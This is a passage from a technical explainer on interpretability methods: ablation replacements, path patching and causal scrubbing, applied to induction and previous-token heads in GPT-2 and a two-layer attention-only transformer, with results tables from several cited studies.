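| Replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
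| None | 60.1% |
| Most common value | 51.3% |
| Mean | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Values from random characters | 27.0% |
| Values from random tokens | 26.1% |
| Values from generated text | 17.9% |

This comparison probably exaggerates the harm of resampling as it is done for induction heads, because the replacements came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text rather than from other texts in the evaluation dataset. Ablating half of all attention coordinates is also a very large intervention. Resampling was not always the worst choice, either. With 90% of the coordinates ablated in RoBERTa, values from random tokens gave a loss of 11.3, compared with 13.0 for zeros, although zeros gave the higher accuracy.

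### The text that supplies the replacement

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a small experiment on GPT-2 to show how much the other input matters. Their prompts have the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number from 0 to 100. The model usually completes the range with another number, and they look for heads that use the value of N.

They compared replacement activations from two sources. One was the same prompt with random noise added to the input, which could make the number unrecognisable as a number. The other was the same prompt with a different number. They suspected that head 6 in layer 5 and head 1 in layer 6 help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number, whatever its value.

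| Activations replaced | Chance of a numerical completion, noisy input | Chance of a numerical completion, different number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Layer 5, head 6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| Layer 6, head 1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

The results fit the suspicion that noise makes both heads look important because it removes the information that N is a number. A different number preserves that information and changes only the value. When all heads are patched from a different number, the model still gives a number just as often, but its choice among numbers changes a lot. The KL divergence for the numerical completions, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, is 3.39, compared with 0.88 for the noisy input.

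Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that using a different number lets them exclude these two heads from the explanation. That seems fair for the head in layer 6, but less so for the one in layer 5. Its effect on the choice among numbers was slightly larger with a different number than with noise (0.008 against 0.006), though both effects are tiny. They also point out that nobody knows the true mechanism, so they cannot tell from the experiment which method represents it better.

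A matched text can test the previous-token head in the staged retrieval hypothesis more precisely than a random text. The experimenter copies the Dursley text, changes the first "urs" to another token, and patches in only the previous-token head's output at "ley" from the copy. That output now encodes the wrong predecessor, while the rest of the text is unchanged. If the induction head no longer attends to "ley", its attention depended on information about that predecessor.

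Replacing a head's activation with its value on a matched text removes only the information that differs between the two texts. The head still passes on whatever they share, so a good prediction under this test does not show that the head is irrelevant. Li and Janson note that suitable pairs are easy to build for simple templates but hard for general behaviour on web text, where a random text from the dataset may be the only practical choice.

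An experimenter who replaces several components must also decide whether their activations come from one text or several. If the two induction heads get theirs from the same text, both may push towards "Potter", as they would in a normal run, whereas with separate texts one may push towards "Potter" and the other towards "Newport". *Causal scrubbing* describes both tests as reasonable, but drawing the texts separately tests a more specific hypothesis because it allows more swaps. Path patching normally reuses one counterfactual input for all the paths it treats as unimportant.

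### Finding the least damaging constant

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component with the constant that does the least damage on the task:

a* = argmin over a of E[ L(M(x, a), M(x)) ]

Here L measures the distance between the altered prediction and the model's original one, and E averages over the task's texts. The search starts at the mean and improves the constant by gradient descent.

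No replacement chosen independently of the current text can do less damage on average than a*, the constant that does the least. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected damage is a weighted average of theirs, and that average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it.

They tested this on GPT-2 with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is John. They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers in turn, and measured damage as the KL divergence from the original predictions. They created matched prompts by replacing the names with other names.

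| Replacement | Average damage | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Matched prompts | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

On average, resampling did about 16 times as much damage as the optimal constant. The methods also ranked components differently, and the ranking from zero ablation agreed least with the ranking from matched prompts. Each method would therefore give a somewhat different list of the "most important" heads.

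When an ablation does more damage than the optimal constant, Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing. That follows from their definitions, but a low score under optimal ablation is still easy to overinterpret. In the example with modules M1, M2 and M3, the optimal constant for M2 would do no more damage than zero, so it would also make M2 look idle. A constant fitted to a template can also supply something that all the prompts share. If the correct token were always at the same position, a constant chosen separately for each position might make the later head attend there without any information from the text.

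In the ten-position example, using any single constant for all positions gives the same loss, 2.30, so the optimal constant is no better than zero.

The choice of replacement can affect how we judge a whole explanation, as well as a single head. Li and Janson compared circuits, sets of connections that should suffice for a task, by ablating everything outside them. For circuits with 1,000 connections on the Mary and John task, optimal ablation did 88% less damage than resampling, 62% less than mean ablation and 32% less than using matched prompts.

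Researchers had already worked out a circuit for this task by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size that Li and Janson's search found did only 29% less damage than the hand-built one. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer connections did 84% to 85% less damage than the hand-built one. The same circuit in the same model therefore looks close to the best possible under optimal ablation and poor under the other methods. Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation, since the circuit's builders had studied the mechanism closely. This evidence is suggestive, but it depends on the hand-built circuit being nearly right, which is part of what such scores are meant to test.

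### Removing a head while keeping the attention patterns

A head can affect later heads by changing what they copy or where they attend. Olsson and colleagues separate these effects with a pattern-preserving ablation. They first run the model normally and save every attention pattern, then run it again with one head's output set to zero and all heads forced to use the saved patterns. The change can then affect what later heads copy, through their values, but not where they attend. In a full ablation, they set the head's output to zero and let the model recompute everything that follows.

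An ideal previous-token head contributes only to the induction head's keys, and the saved pattern already includes the result. After a pattern-preserving ablation, the induction head in the ten-position example would still give the match a weight of 0.997, and the loss would stay at 0.02, whereas a full zero ablation would raise it to 2.30.

Olsson and colleagues present results for individual heads from pattern-preserving ablation, which is a reasonable way to measure what induction heads contribute. For an induction head in the last layer, preserving the patterns makes no difference, because no later head reads its output. But a small effect from ablating a previous-token head in this way would not count against the two-step account, because the method preserves the link that the account describes.

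Comparing the two ablations shows how much a head contributes by directing later attention, but it does not separate effects on queries from effects on keys. Measuring the later head's attention is a more direct check. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such an experiment in a large model. The model's context matching heads carry information about which context the current token belongs to, which helps later induction heads when the same token has different successors in different contexts. Zeroing one context matching head substantially reduced a later induction head's attention to the right successor. This is good evidence that the later head depends on the earlier one, but it does not show which of the later head's inputs is involved.

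In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) zero the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and, as a separate intervention, block only the induction pattern in those heads. The second intervention helps separate the lookup from the heads' other functions. A head that both repeats names and performs induction would lose both functions under zero ablation, but could still repeat names if the experimenter blocked only its attention to the token after a match.

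### When an unnatural activation gives the right answer

All these interventions can produce activations that ordinary text never does, but this isn't always a problem. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if Wv = 0 for a weight matrix W, adding v to an activation h doesn't change W's output, because W(h + v) = Wh. Similarly, in the ten-position example, a huge constant vector at every position would be far outside the normal range, but the softmax would cancel it and leave attention uniform. The same vector could still change the output of another head that reads it as a value, so whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being tested.

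They call a divergence pernicious when it activates a route the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. The intervention may then produce the answer the hypothesis predicts, but for the wrong reason. They demonstrate this in small artificial networks. In language models, they show that several common interventions move activations away from their usual distribution, but they don't take this as proof that conclusions from those interventions are wrong.

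Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a test in which they could tell when an intervention had succeeded by the wrong route. They added hidden units to four language models with between 124 million and about 7 billion parameters. Each unit had a threshold above anything its input reached on the test prompts, so it stayed off in normal runs. An intervention could push the input over the threshold and switch the unit on. Liu and Chen then repeated the intervention with the hidden units disabled. If the answer changed back, the intervention's original success had depended on them.

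Checking whether the replaced activation looked natural did not detect these false successes. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance in every model, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. False successes often had activations closer to normal ones than genuine successes did.

Liu and Chen had more success with later layers. Their method restricts later MLP neurons to the values they take in ordinary runs with the same output, then measures how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears. When the hidden route pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, the method identified false successes with scores of 0.82 to 1.00. When every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual, the scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A refined version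 helped in only some of those cases.

These results show that false successes are possible, but not that they are common. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual neurons outside their usual range. A more worrying case occurred in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of one intervention's successes depended on unusual neuron activity. Liu and Chen had trained that intervention to change the verb's number while barring it from the directions that normally carry that information.

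The risk seems greatest when an optimiser chooses the replacement. Liu and Chen trained interventions on the pronoun task. When the hidden units produced visibly unusual neuron values, 81% to 100% of the interventions' successes came mainly through those units. Optimal ablation also uses an optimiser, and Li and Janson acknowledge that it may bring in mechanisms the model did not previously use. They think this unlikely on complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. Plain resampling does not search for a value that gives a particular answer, so it is less likely to act through a hidden route.

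It is unclear how far the figures apply to induction heads. Liu and Chen studied pronouns and verb agreement, and their check covers only MLP neurons. The two-layer attention-only model has none, so a comparable check there would have to examine attention patterns and head outputs.

### Matching the replacement to the question

| Question about the previous-token head | Suitable replacement |
|---|---|
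| Can the model do without it? | Zero, with the optimal constant as a check |
| Does the model need more than its average output? | The mean |
| Does the model use anything in its output that varies between texts? | Its output on another text from the dataset |
| Does the model use the identity of the preceding token? | Its output on a copy of the text with that token changed |
| Does it work by directing later attention? | Zero, with and without saved attention patterns |

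When the methods give different results, the induction head's attention can help explain why. Suppose the model copies well after zero ablation of the previous-token head but badly after resampling. If the induction head still attends to the right position after zero ablation, another head is probably supplying the information that identifies that position. If resampling shifts most of the induction head's attention to one wrong position, and the current token appears just before that position in the text used for resampling, the cause is a false match.

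Path patching and causal scrubbing usually replace activations with ones computed on real texts, because they test whether certain activations can be swapped without changing the behaviour. Zeroing those activations would instead test whether the model needs them.

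## Path patching: which links between the two heads carry the lookup

To test whether the lookup depends on the preceding token, we can replace the previous-token head's output with its output on a copy of the text with one token changed. This doesn't show which later head uses the information about that token, or for what. Path patching can show both, because it changes the head's output only on its way to one chosen place.

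### What a whole-head swap mixes together

In a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, swapping the previous-token head's output at "ley", position 3, can affect the prediction at position 42 through the key or the value of any of the eight second-layer heads. That makes 16 routes, but the two-step account needs only the route through the key for each induction head. Swapping the output at every position also changes the eight queries at position 42 and the previous-token head's direct contribution to the logits, which brings the total to 25 routes. A drop in performance combines the effects of all of them.

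Lookup accuracy collapsed when Xu ablated the strong previous-token heads. Xu took this as confirmation that those heads build the induction heads' keys, but accuracy would also have collapsed if they fed the induction heads' values or a third group of heads that the lookup needs.

Ablating whole heads can also hide a link that matters. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is Mary. Three late heads copy "Mary" to the output, but ablating all three reduced the model's preference for Mary over John by only 5%, because other heads took over. The preference fell sharply when the researchers changed only what each of the three sent directly to the logits and held all other heads fixed.

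### One sender and one receiver

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in that study. The experimenter chooses a sender, which is an attention head, and a receiver, which is the query, key or value input of later heads or the final state of the residual stream. The test takes four runs of the model:

1. Run it on the counterfactual text and save the sender's output.
2. Run it on the reference text and save the output of every head.
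3. Run it on the reference text with the sender's output from run 1 and all other heads fixed at their outputs from run 2. Record what arrives at the receiver.
4. Run it on the reference text again and replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Let everything later respond, and measure the score.

Fixing the other heads in run 3 prevents the sender from affecting the receiver through them. The MLP layers are still recomputed, so a "direct" link in GPT-2 includes paths through those layers. *HydraHead* (2026) describes path patching in the same sender-to-receiver form.

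In a two-layer attention-only model, no head stands between the previous-token head and the induction head, so run 3 amounts to a subtraction. Let h be the previous-token head's output at "ley" on the reference text and h′ its output there on the counterfactual. Leaving out layer normalisation, the induction head's new key at "ley" is

k′_3 = k_3 + W_K(h′ − h)

and its attention score for that position changes by q_42 · W_K(h′ − h). If the head matches on the mark "urs came before", the score falls and attention moves elsewhere. The value at "ley" stays the same, so any damage must come from where the head attends and not from what it copies.

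The previous-token head's attention pattern would not show this. *APP* (2025) plots the pattern of one such head in GPT-2 on an original and an altered text, and the two patterns match although the tokens differ. The head attends to the preceding position in both texts, and altering the text changes only what it reads there.

Wang and colleagues used the method to trace GPT-2's computation backwards from the logits, one group of heads at a time. Among the heads they reached were two that behave like induction heads. At the second "John", these attend to "went", the token after the first "John". The researchers then tried earlier heads as senders to the keys at "went". Heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the largest helpful effects, and both attend mainly to the preceding token. (The number before the point is the layer and the number after it is the head, both counted from zero.)

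They also patched paths into the induction heads' queries at the second "John" and found no significant effect. This bears on an alternative mechanism that Olsson and colleagues describe in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the first copy of the token and passes its position to the induction head's query. GPT-2 does have heads that attend from the second "John" to the first, and they affect the answer, but apparently not by this route. The test covered only one family of sentences, so GPT-2 may use this mechanism on other text.

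The result supports the address and the match, but not the copying step, because the induction heads' output doesn't raise the probability of "went" in these sentences. Instead, it helps a later group of heads locate the repeated name, and those heads steer attention away from it.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found another use for induction heads in the larger GPT-2 Medium. Their prompts list three coloured objects and ask for the colour of one. They patched into the queries of the heads that copy the answer and found a few heads that gather information about the question. Patching into the values of those heads then led back to induction heads, which had detected the repeated object name.

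Merullo and colleagues tested the middle step differently, by blocking the gathering heads from attending to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to a random choice among the three colours. Blocking three random heads from the same layers in the same way left accuracy at 49.9%. They also found that replacing what one group of heads sent to the copying heads' queries improved the model's preference for the right colour by about 1% to 3%, so a link can carry information that the model uses but that slightly hurts its performance.

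### Giving every path its own input

Sender-to-receiver patching tests one link by breaking it. Testing whether a set of links is sufficient requires changing all the others at once, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method to do this.

They illustrate it with a network of two layer functions, f0 and f1, each with a skip connection that adds the layer's input to its output:

G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

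The input x appears four times because it can take four routes to the output. In the ordinary network all four share one value. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy every part of the computation whose result goes to more than one place, and repeat this until each route has an input of its own:

G_T(x0, x1, x2, x3) = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

| Input | Route to the output |
|---|---|
| x0 | Skips both layers |
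| x1 | Goes through f0, then skips f1 |
| x2 | Skips f0, then goes through f1 |
| x3 | Goes through f0, then f1 |

If all four inputs are equal, the copied network computes exactly what the original does. To test a hypothesis, the experimenter feeds the reference input to the paths that are important under the hypothesis and the counterfactual input to the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output doesn't change.

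As a simple example, let f0(x) = 2x and f1(x) = x², with a reference input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 2.

| Inputs that get the counterfactual | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 |
| x0 | 13 | 1 |
| x1 | 14 | 2 |
| x2 | 19 | 7 |
| x3 | 28 | 16 |
| x1 and x3 | 30 | 18 |
| x2 and x3 | 39 | 27 |
| All four | 42 | 30 |

If f1 ignored what f0 writes, changing x3 would not affect the output. It moves the output from 12 to 28, so that hypothesis fails. Replacing the whole output of f0 changes x1 and x3 together. The output then changes by 18, but this test can't show that 16 of that comes through f1. The table also shows that effects need not add up. Changing x2 alone adds 7 and changing x3 alone adds 16, but changing both adds 27 rather than 23, because f1 squares their combined contribution. Attention is also nonlinear, so the same thing happens when an experimenter combines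 claims about queries, keys and values.

A real transformer has many more routes. In the two-layer model with eight heads per layer, information can skip both layers, go through a first-layer head alone, or enter a second-layer head. Each second-layer head has three inputs, and each input can receive information from any of the eight first-layer heads or from the skip connection. That makes 1 + 8 + 8 × 3 × 9 = 225 kinds of route, before counting token positions, and 54 of them pass through one of the two induction heads.

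Splitting the paths also answers an objection from Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*. They point out that changing one link between two components affects every path that shares the link. For instance, swapping what the previous-token head sends to the induction head's key changes the information from every token that the previous-token head attended to. In the split graph, the paths from "urs" and "D" through that head to the key have separate inputs.

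The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so Brunello and colleagues make the search feasible by starting at the logits and extending a path backwards only while its measured contribution stays above a threshold. They assume that a longer path never contributes more than the shorter one it extends, which could fail if two branches cancel. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, their search found 97.5% of the components in the hand-built circuit of Wang and colleagues but only 47.6% of its links. They attribute the gap to the much larger number of possible links.

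### Why the replaced paths share one text

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give several reasons for using the same counterfactual text on every unimportant path.

Two paths can cancel each other. Suppose a skip connection carries x and a parallel path computes f0(x) = −x, so their sum is always zero. If both paths receive the counterfactual input 2, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0, as in the original network. If the skip connection receives 2 and f0 receives 7, the sum is −5, which the original network never produces. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues want the pair to count as unimportant, even though changing either path alone would alter the result. Such cancellation could occur in a transformer if a first-layer head erased information that an embedding had put in the residual stream.

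The same problem arises when several components do the same job and a later one averages their outputs. Suppose three components each output +1 or −1 depending on the text. If they are all patched from the same counterfactual text, the average is +1 or −1. If each is patched from a different text, the average can be 1/3, which the later component never computes in an ordinary run.

Sharing also keeps the result from depending on how finely the experimenter divides the graph. If an experimenter splits an unimportant head into two parts that add up to it, the parts still add up to the head's output on the shared text, so together they remain unimportant. With separate texts, the two parts together might appear important. Sharing also saves computation, because the software can calculate f0 on the counterfactual once and reuse the result on every path that needs it.

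The drawback is that the test is more lenient. An explanation can pass while leaving out two active routes whose effects happen to cancel on the chosen texts, though they may not cancel on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept this because they limit their claims to the texts they test.

### The two-step account in a two-layer model

They applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, trained on web text. They chose head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as the induction heads, based on the model's attention patterns. The model adds information about position to queries and keys but not to values, so no head can write a position into the residual stream, which rules out the alternative mechanism from GPT-2.

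The test data were the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts that the model had not seen in training. For each reference text, the researchers drew another at random as the counterfactual and measured the change in loss at every token. In the baseline, all paths through heads 1.5 and 1.6 get the counterfactual text and all other paths get the reference text. The average absolute change in loss was 0.702, which counts as 0% explained.

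The minimal account's claims about values, queries and keys were first tested separately. The key claim is looser than the textbook version because it lets head 0.0 pass on any token up to the attended position, not just the preceding one. Even so, none of the claims did very well, and together they explained little more than a quarter of the heads' effect.

| Paths kept into the induction heads | Values | Queries | Keys | All three |
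|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal account | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| With same-position routes | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |

The minimal account scores 28.2%, and it still changes the loss by an average of about 0.50 per token, compared with 0.70 when the induction heads get no relevant information. The separate tests leave 35.9%, 51.3% and 46.7% unexplained. These again add up to more than the combined test leaves unexplained (133.9% against 71.8%), so some of the damage must overlap. For example, if a wrong key has already sent the head's attention to the wrong place, spoiling the value at the right place makes little further difference.

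The result for keys means that when head 0.0 is the only route to the keys, the change in loss is 53.3% smaller than in the baseline. It does not mean that head 0.0 supplies 53.3% of the address, and it does not show that the link is necessary. To test necessity, one would break the link and leave the rest intact, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2.

### First-layer heads that repeat the current token

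The first revision came from looking at the first-layer attention patterns, where several heads often attend from a position to itself. When a head does this, its output is a transformed copy of the current token, and the induction heads could have learned to read that copy in addition to the original embedding.

The researchers therefore added eight paths to the query claim, one through each first-layer head, starting from the current token. To test this, they computed the query on a spliced text that took its last token from the reference and everything before it from the counterfactual. They also added the matching eight paths to the value claim, starting from the token at the attended position.

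Both claims improved by more than twenty points, as the lower row of the table shows. So the minimal account is wrong to say that no earlier head carries information from the token to the induction head's query or value. It is much more accurate about what the query and value contain. When the current token is "urs" and the head attends to "ley", the query mostly carries "urs" and the value mostly carries "ley", by whatever route the information arrives. I think this is a modest correction to the staged retrieval hypothesis, but it matters to anyone who infers the mechanism from the weights and looks only at the direct route.

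The revised key claim included the other first-layer heads but allowed them to pass on only the token just before the attended position. This raised the figure only slightly, from 53.3% (also given as 53.5% in the paper) to 55.8%.

### Addresses longer than one token

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took the small gain as a sign that the keys also use earlier tokens. The attention patterns suggested that this information comes through head 0.6, which spread its attention over several recent tokens, while head 0.0 seemed to attend almost entirely to the preceding token. In a different model, Elhage and colleagues had found a head like 0.6 that fed two of the induction heads.

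A longer address would let the model match a phrase instead of a single token. One of the researchers' examples is the song lyric "I missed you so bad I missed you so". After the first "so" the model predicts "much", and after the second it correctly predicts "bad". The word "so" alone is a poor guide to the next word, but a match on "missed you so" is strong evidence for "bad".

In the next version of the hypothesis, the keys therefore depended on the three tokens before the attended position, and the queries depended on the current token and the two before it. Three tokens was the shortest window that worked well. The proportion explained rose from 52.5% to 59.5% when only the query and key claims were tested, and from 48.6% to 55.2% when the value claim was included.

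This gain is smaller than the one from the same-position routes, but it changes the account more. The first stage still writes an address and the second still matches it, but the address now describes a short stretch of text, and head 0.0 is not the only component that writes it. In the Dursley example, a head can't distinguish the "ley" of "Dursley" from the "ary" of "bursary" using only the preceding "urs", but it can if it also has information about what came before "urs".

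Adding the restriction on values lowers the score by only 4.3 points, from 59.5% to 55.2%, so most of the hypothesis's remaining error concerns where the induction heads attend.

### Reading single predictions

An average gives no hint of what is missing, so the researchers looked at individual tokens. Path patching attribution fixes one reference text, draws many counterfactual texts and computes, for each token,

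average of (loss with the hypothesis's unimportant paths replaced − original loss)

Unlike the proportion explained, this measure keeps its sign. It is positive if the replaced paths had been helping the model predict that token and negative if they had been hurting the prediction.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues replace all paths through head 1.5 on a newspaper article about the musician Jon Batiste, which mentions the "Newport Folk Festival and the Newport Jazz Festival". At the second "Newport", the original model predicts "Folk" again, as induction would suggest. The patched model is worse at induction, so it gives "Jazz" a higher probability and gets a lower loss. Without its sign, this difference in loss would look like any other error, but the sign shows that head 1.5 is doing induction where induction is wrong.

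Without head 1.5, the model tended to do worse on other tokens, such as "Bat" (the start of "Batiste") and "Newport", when they had already appeared. The researchers propose that head 1.5 also follows a cruder rule, which they call parroting: a token that has already appeared is likely to appear again, whatever precedes it. The head could do this by attending to earlier tokens in proportion to how often such tokens recur, and copying them.

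The "Batiste" example is better evidence than the "Newport" one. The article first has "Jon Batiste" and then "Mr. Batiste", so a match on the preceding word can't explain why head 1.5 would help with the second mention. "Newport" follows "the" both times, so ordinary induction from "the" could contribute. The researchers replaced everything that passes through head 1.5, so the picture shows the head's whole effect, not only the part their hypothesis had missed. The attention patterns add some support, since in another article the head repeatedly attends to words such as "Brazil" and "UFC" regardless of context.

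One head can both parrot and do induction because its attention scores add the two influences before the softmax. Suppose there are ten positions, with invented scores of 3 for a name that tends to recur and 0 for each of the other nine. The head gives the name e³ / (e³ + 9) ≈ 0.69 of its attention and copies it. If one of the other positions now matches the current token and scores 8, that position gets about 0.99 of the attention and the name gets less than 0.01. The head would therefore do induction when there is a match and parrot otherwise.

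### Checking parroting on two kinds of token

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the three-token hypothesis on two subsets of the data to separate the two behaviours. The induction subset comes from *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* and is chosen by the current token. The repeats subset contains tokens that have already occurred in the text and are not among the 200 most common. The last row below is calculated from the other two.

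| | All tokens | Induction subset | Repeats subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change under the hypothesis | 0.244 | 0.219 | 0.777 |
| Average change under the baseline | 0.432 | 0.907 | 1.444 |
| Proportion explained | 43.5% | 75.9% | 46.2% |

The baseline for all tokens is 0.432, not the 0.702 reported earlier, and the paper does not explain the difference. If the three-token hypothesis explains 55.2% of 0.702, it should leave a change of about 0.314, but the table lists 0.244. Both rows must therefore come from a narrower intervention, most likely one that covers only head 1.5, as in the Batiste example, while head 1.6 runs normally.

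If that is right, the hypothesis explains 43.5% of the effect of head 1.5 and 55.2% of the effect of the two heads together. That would fit the suspicion that head 1.5 has a second function and that head 1.6 is closer to a pure induction head, although the comparison is rough because the effects overlap.

Staged retrieval with a three-token address accounts for about three-quarters of the effect on the subset where induction tends to help, and less than half on the subset where an uncommon word simply recurs. Parroting predicts this difference. But the researchers chose the repeats subset by looking at the correct answer, so it excludes the cases where parroting would have suggested the wrong word. The staged retrieval hypothesis also does no better on all tokens than on repeats, so parroting may not be the only thing it leaves out.

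The baseline of 0.907 is also inconsistent with the causal scrubbing results. On the same kind of subset, the causal scrubbing researchers reported an average loss of 0.160 for the original model and 0.213 without the induction heads. Losses can't be negative, so the average absolute change between those two runs can be at most the sum of these averages, 0.373. The two studies must differ in the model, the tokens or the way they average, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

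### Adding the paths for parroting

To parrot, head 1.5 needs information about the token at the position it might attend to. The final hypothesis therefore included paths carrying that information to the head's keys, both directly and through the first-layer heads. The proportion explained rose from 55.2% to 73.5%, the score for the complete set of paths through both induction heads. The average change in loss fell to about 0.19.

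This improves the explanation of the heads much more than it strengthens the case for staged retrieval, because parroting requires no address from an earlier layer and a one-layer model could do it. The 18.3 points may not all come from parroting, since the added paths let head 1.5 use the attended token for anything, including choosing better between two matching positions.

The gains of 20.4, 6.6 and 18.3 points also depend on the order in which the researchers added the paths. Parroting might have gained more or less if they had added it first. Keeping every path scores 100% by definition, so adding even arbitrary paths tends to raise the score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not add an equal number of arbitrary paths for comparison, so it is unclear how much of each gain came from choosing the right ones. The score measures whether the chosen paths are sufficient, so even a high score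 would leave open whether the model uses other paths too.

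## Causal scrubbing: how a whole explanation is turned into one test

In path patching, the paths under test always get the reference input, so they can carry any information in it. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues kept the path from the preceding token through head 0.0 to the induction heads' keys, all the information about that token could pass. A good score would show that the path matters, but not whether the keys use the token's exact identity or only, say, the fact that it belongs to a surname.

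Causal scrubbing tests such claims by replacing the activations on the important paths too. Each replacement comes from another text that shares the feature the activation is hypothesized to carry. If the key depends only on "urs" having come before, any text with "urs" in that place should work equally well.

### A hypothesis in three parts

The behaviour to explain is the average of some function f over a dataset D. For a language model, each item in D is a text with its correct next token, and f runs the model and computes the loss. *Causal scrubbing* defines a hypothesis as three things:

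- G is a graph of the computation behind f. Its nodes are activations, and an edge leads from each activation to those that depend on it directly.
- I, the interpretation, is a second and usually much smaller graph. Its nodes are features that a person can understand, such as "the token at position 2".
- c is a mapping that pairs each node of I with a node of G.

The mapping must send each feature of I to a different part of G, and wherever I has an edge between two features, G must have an edge between the corresponding parts. It must also map input to input and output to output. Under the hypothesis, any part of G that no feature maps to is unimportant.

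The mapping doesn't specify how an activation encodes its feature. An experimenter can pair a head's output with "the token at position 2" without finding out which direction in the vector stands for "urs". The test requires only the claim that if two texts have the same value for a feature, the model can use the paired activation from either text.

### From the output back to the input

The algorithm works backwards through G:

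1. Draw a text at random from D. Start at the output node, with this as the current text.
2. For each important input to the node, draw a text that agrees with the current text on the paired feature. Compute that input by applying steps 2 to 4 to it, with the newly drawn text as the current text.
3. For the node's unimportant inputs, draw one text from the whole of D, run the model on it normally and use the activations from that run.
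4. Compute the node from all these inputs. At the input of the model, where the recursion ends, use the current text itself.
5. Repeat for many starting texts and average the results.

If the hypothesis is right, the scrubbed model's average loss should be close to the original model's. Causal scrubbing compares averages because some of a model's behaviour may be noise, and matching the full distribution of outputs would require explaining the noise as well.

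Steps 2 and 3 follow a single rule. For every unimportant activation, an experimenter could add a feature to I that has the same value on all texts. All texts would then match on that feature, so any of them could supply the activation.

*Causal scrubbing* illustrates the recursion with a small network that takes three numbers. Under the hypothesis, activation A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether at least one of them is. If the starting input is (5, 6, 7), the value of D can come from (8, 0, 4), because at least one of its first two numbers is also greater than 3. Everything that feeds D then has to match (8, 0, 4) instead of the starting input. A can come from (4, 1, 9), whose first number is also greater than 3. B has to come from an input whose second number is 3 or less, such as (2, 3, 5), although the second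 number was originally 6. D now combines a yes from A with a no from B, so its answer should still be yes.

The procedure above requires the text that supplies A to agree on A's own feature. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft of the same work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, gives pseudocode that instead checks agreement on the feature of the node that A feeds into, which can reject a correct hypothesis. For example, the inputs (5, 0, 1) and (0, 6, 1) agree on D's feature, but taking A from the second and B from the first gives a no for both, which changes D's answer.

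When agreement is required on each input's own feature, A and B both match the text drawn for D, so D receives each combination of yes and no as often as it would in ordinary runs. *Causal scrubbing* proves in its appendix that the same holds at every node of the interpretation, and that the choice of texts is otherwise as random as possible, meaning that it has maximum entropy.

### Which texts can supply the address

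In the Dursley example, "urs" and "ley" are at positions 2 and 3, and the second "urs" is at position 42. The minimal account allows these replacements:

| Activation | What it carries under the hypothesis | Texts that may supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head's output at position 3, for the key | The token at position 2 | Any with "urs" at position 2 |
| Embedding at position 3, for the key | Nothing relevant | Any |
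| Embedding at position 42, for the query | The token at position 42 | Any with "urs" at position 42 |
| Embedding at position 3, for the value | The token at position 3 | Any with "ley" at position 3 |
| First-layer heads' outputs, for the query and value | Nothing relevant | Any |

A text that begins with "Bursary", split into B, urs and ary, can therefore supply the previous-token head's output at position 3. Its third token is different and it may not mention Dursley, but it has "urs" at position 2, as required. A text with "urs" only at position 30 doesn't qualify, because the algorithm replaces each activation with the same activation at the same position in another run. The same rule applies at other positions, so the head's output at position 17 must come from a text with the right token at position 16.

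In one run, the mark might come from the "Bursary" text, the value from a text that begins with "Bexley" (B, ex, ley), and the query from a text whose 42nd token is the "urs" of "nursery". None of these texts needs to contain a repeated phrase. If the minimal account is complete, the induction head should still attend to position 3 and raise the probability of "ley".

The experimenter can also make a claim about the induction head's whole output, for instance that it carries only the identity of the token that followed the earlier copy. The experimenter can then take the output from any text where the lookup leads to "ley", such as one that contains "Wesley" (W, es, ley) and later "Wes". That text becomes the current one, so the mark and the query must now both encode "es". If the real head writes more strongly when three tokens match than when one does, its output also carries the length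 of the match, and swaps between texts with different match lengths will change the loss.

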